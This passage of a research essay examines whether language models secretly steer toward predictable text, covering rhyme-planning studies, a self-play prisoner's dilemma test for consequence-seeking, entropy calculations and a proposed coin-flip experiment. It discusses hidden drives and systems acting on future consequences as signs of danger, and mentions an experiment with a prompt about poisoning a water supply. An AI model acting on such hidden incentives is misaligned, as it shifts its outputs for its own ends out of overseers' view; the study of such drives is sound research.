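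Other studies show that planning is easy to overestimate. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could identify the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the end of the first line. Replacing that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the rhyme in 67% of Gemma-3-27B's completions but in at most 7% of any other model's. The other models contained information about the rhyme at that point but did not use it there, and instead took the rhyme from the word they had to rhyme with.

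Ma and Rui also tried to predict later tokens in general text from a model's internal state. Their classifiers did no better than guessing from word frequencies when predicting eight tokens ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rapid decline for chains of thought. Neither study focuses on base models, but both suggest that a model's internal state contains little detail about what it will write more than a few words later.

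Such short foresight would make it hard for a model to steer towards a particular distant sentence. It would interfere less with steering towards predictable text, because a model doesn't need to predict the exact words of a legal notice to estimate that they will be easier to predict than a poem's.

As with "an" before "accountant", the planning in these experiments is also what accurate prediction requires, so it is not evidence of steering.

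### A game against one's future self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) proposes a test of whether a system acts on the later consequences of its choices. It adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here a system plays each round against its own move from the previous round. For example, cooperating might lose the system 1 point now and add 3 points in the next round. A system that maximizes only its current-round score should always defect, while one that also optimizes for later rounds should cooperate.

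The test was designed for learning algorithms. Some fail it by learning to cooperate, even though they are set to maximise only the current reward. One example is a form of Q-learning (a method that estimates the value of each action) with the weight on future rewards set to zero. An objective that ignores the future therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will ignore it too.

The test is harder to apply to a base model, which has no score to maximise. One could explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. One could instead fine-tune the model with rewards for the current round only and see whether it still cooperates. A researcher who proposed this would treat cooperation as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous system. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the result would not describe what pretraining alone produces.

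Imitation is a problem for both versions. The training corpus contains many examples of people giving something up now for a later benefit, and many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. A consequence-blind model could cooperate because it predicts that a sensible player would. A model could also defect because the text resembles a lesson about selfish players, so defection would not prove that it is consequence-blind either. An invented language or an unfamiliar game might make imitation less likely, but experimenters would have to show that the model was not carrying over a familiar pattern. The test also concerns rewards in later rounds, so it does not directly measure whether a model prefers text that is easy to predict.

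### What rising entropy rules out

The rise in entropy that Cao and colleagues measured in sampled text is more relevant to a general preference for predictable text, because a model with that preference should avoid tokens that make later text less predictable.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many future tokens the supposed drive covers. Suppose a rare token would derail a text and add 4 nats of entropy to each of the next 500 tokens, or 2,000 nats in total. If the drive covered all 500, a strength β of only 0.001 would multiply the rare token's probability by e⁻², making it about a seventh as likely. This would remove most of the drift that begins with such tokens. If the drive covered only ten tokens, the total would be 40 nats and the same β would reduce the probability by just 4%, which would be almost impossible to see in the overall rise.

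Rising entropy is therefore strong evidence against a general, long-range drive in a model that can predict which tokens lead to disorder, but weak evidence against a drive that extends only a few words ahead or acts only in certain contexts. The measurements are averages, and some sampled texts become too predictable. A drive could also exist but have no effect because the model fails to predict that its text will become disordered. In prose, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, so there is no sign that a drive grows with scale, although larger models seem to look ahead more.

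Comparing entropy with log loss can even miss a tilt completely, because the two are equal for a 50/50 prediction whatever the true probabilities are. If a preference for predictable text raised the probability of "a" from 40% to 50% in the zoo example, one could detect it only by comparing that probability with how often "a" comes next.

### Testing the preference directly

The coin-flip and toxic-answer experiments varied how pleasant or harmful the outcomes were, not how predictable they were. The results for the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still give a hint about whether it favors predictable text. If the program for poisoning the water supply had 100 nats more entropy than the dice calculation, a drive toward predictable text with β = 0.01 would have given the dice task a probability of 73% instead of 50%. But Marks and colleagues did not compare the entropies of the continuations,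 and the text might have continued with a refusal instead of a program.

A more direct version would tie one side of the coin to writing the letter "a" 200 times and the other to writing a 200-word story. A story of 250 tokens at 2.5 nats each would have 625 nats of entropy, while the string of letters would have almost none. Even a drive with β = 0.001 would then give the letter side a probability of 65%, and one with β = 0.01 would give it more than 99%. Half of the prompts should swap the sides to cancel out any preference for "heads" or "tails".

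The test would also need a control for association, like the one the researchers planned in 2022. The control prompts would include the same two tasks but make clear that the text ends after the coin lands. A model that favours the easy outcome because of what it would have to predict next should do so only when the task follows, while a model that merely associates "heads" with simple text should favour heads in both cases.

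Even then, 50% might not be the right answer for a base model, because authors choose which coin flips to write about. Few people would publish a page of 200 identical letters, so in real documents the story might follow more than half of the flips. Training a small model on an artificial corpus would avoid this problem, because the experimenter could make each outcome follow exactly half of the flips. The result might not apply to larger models, which look further ahead.
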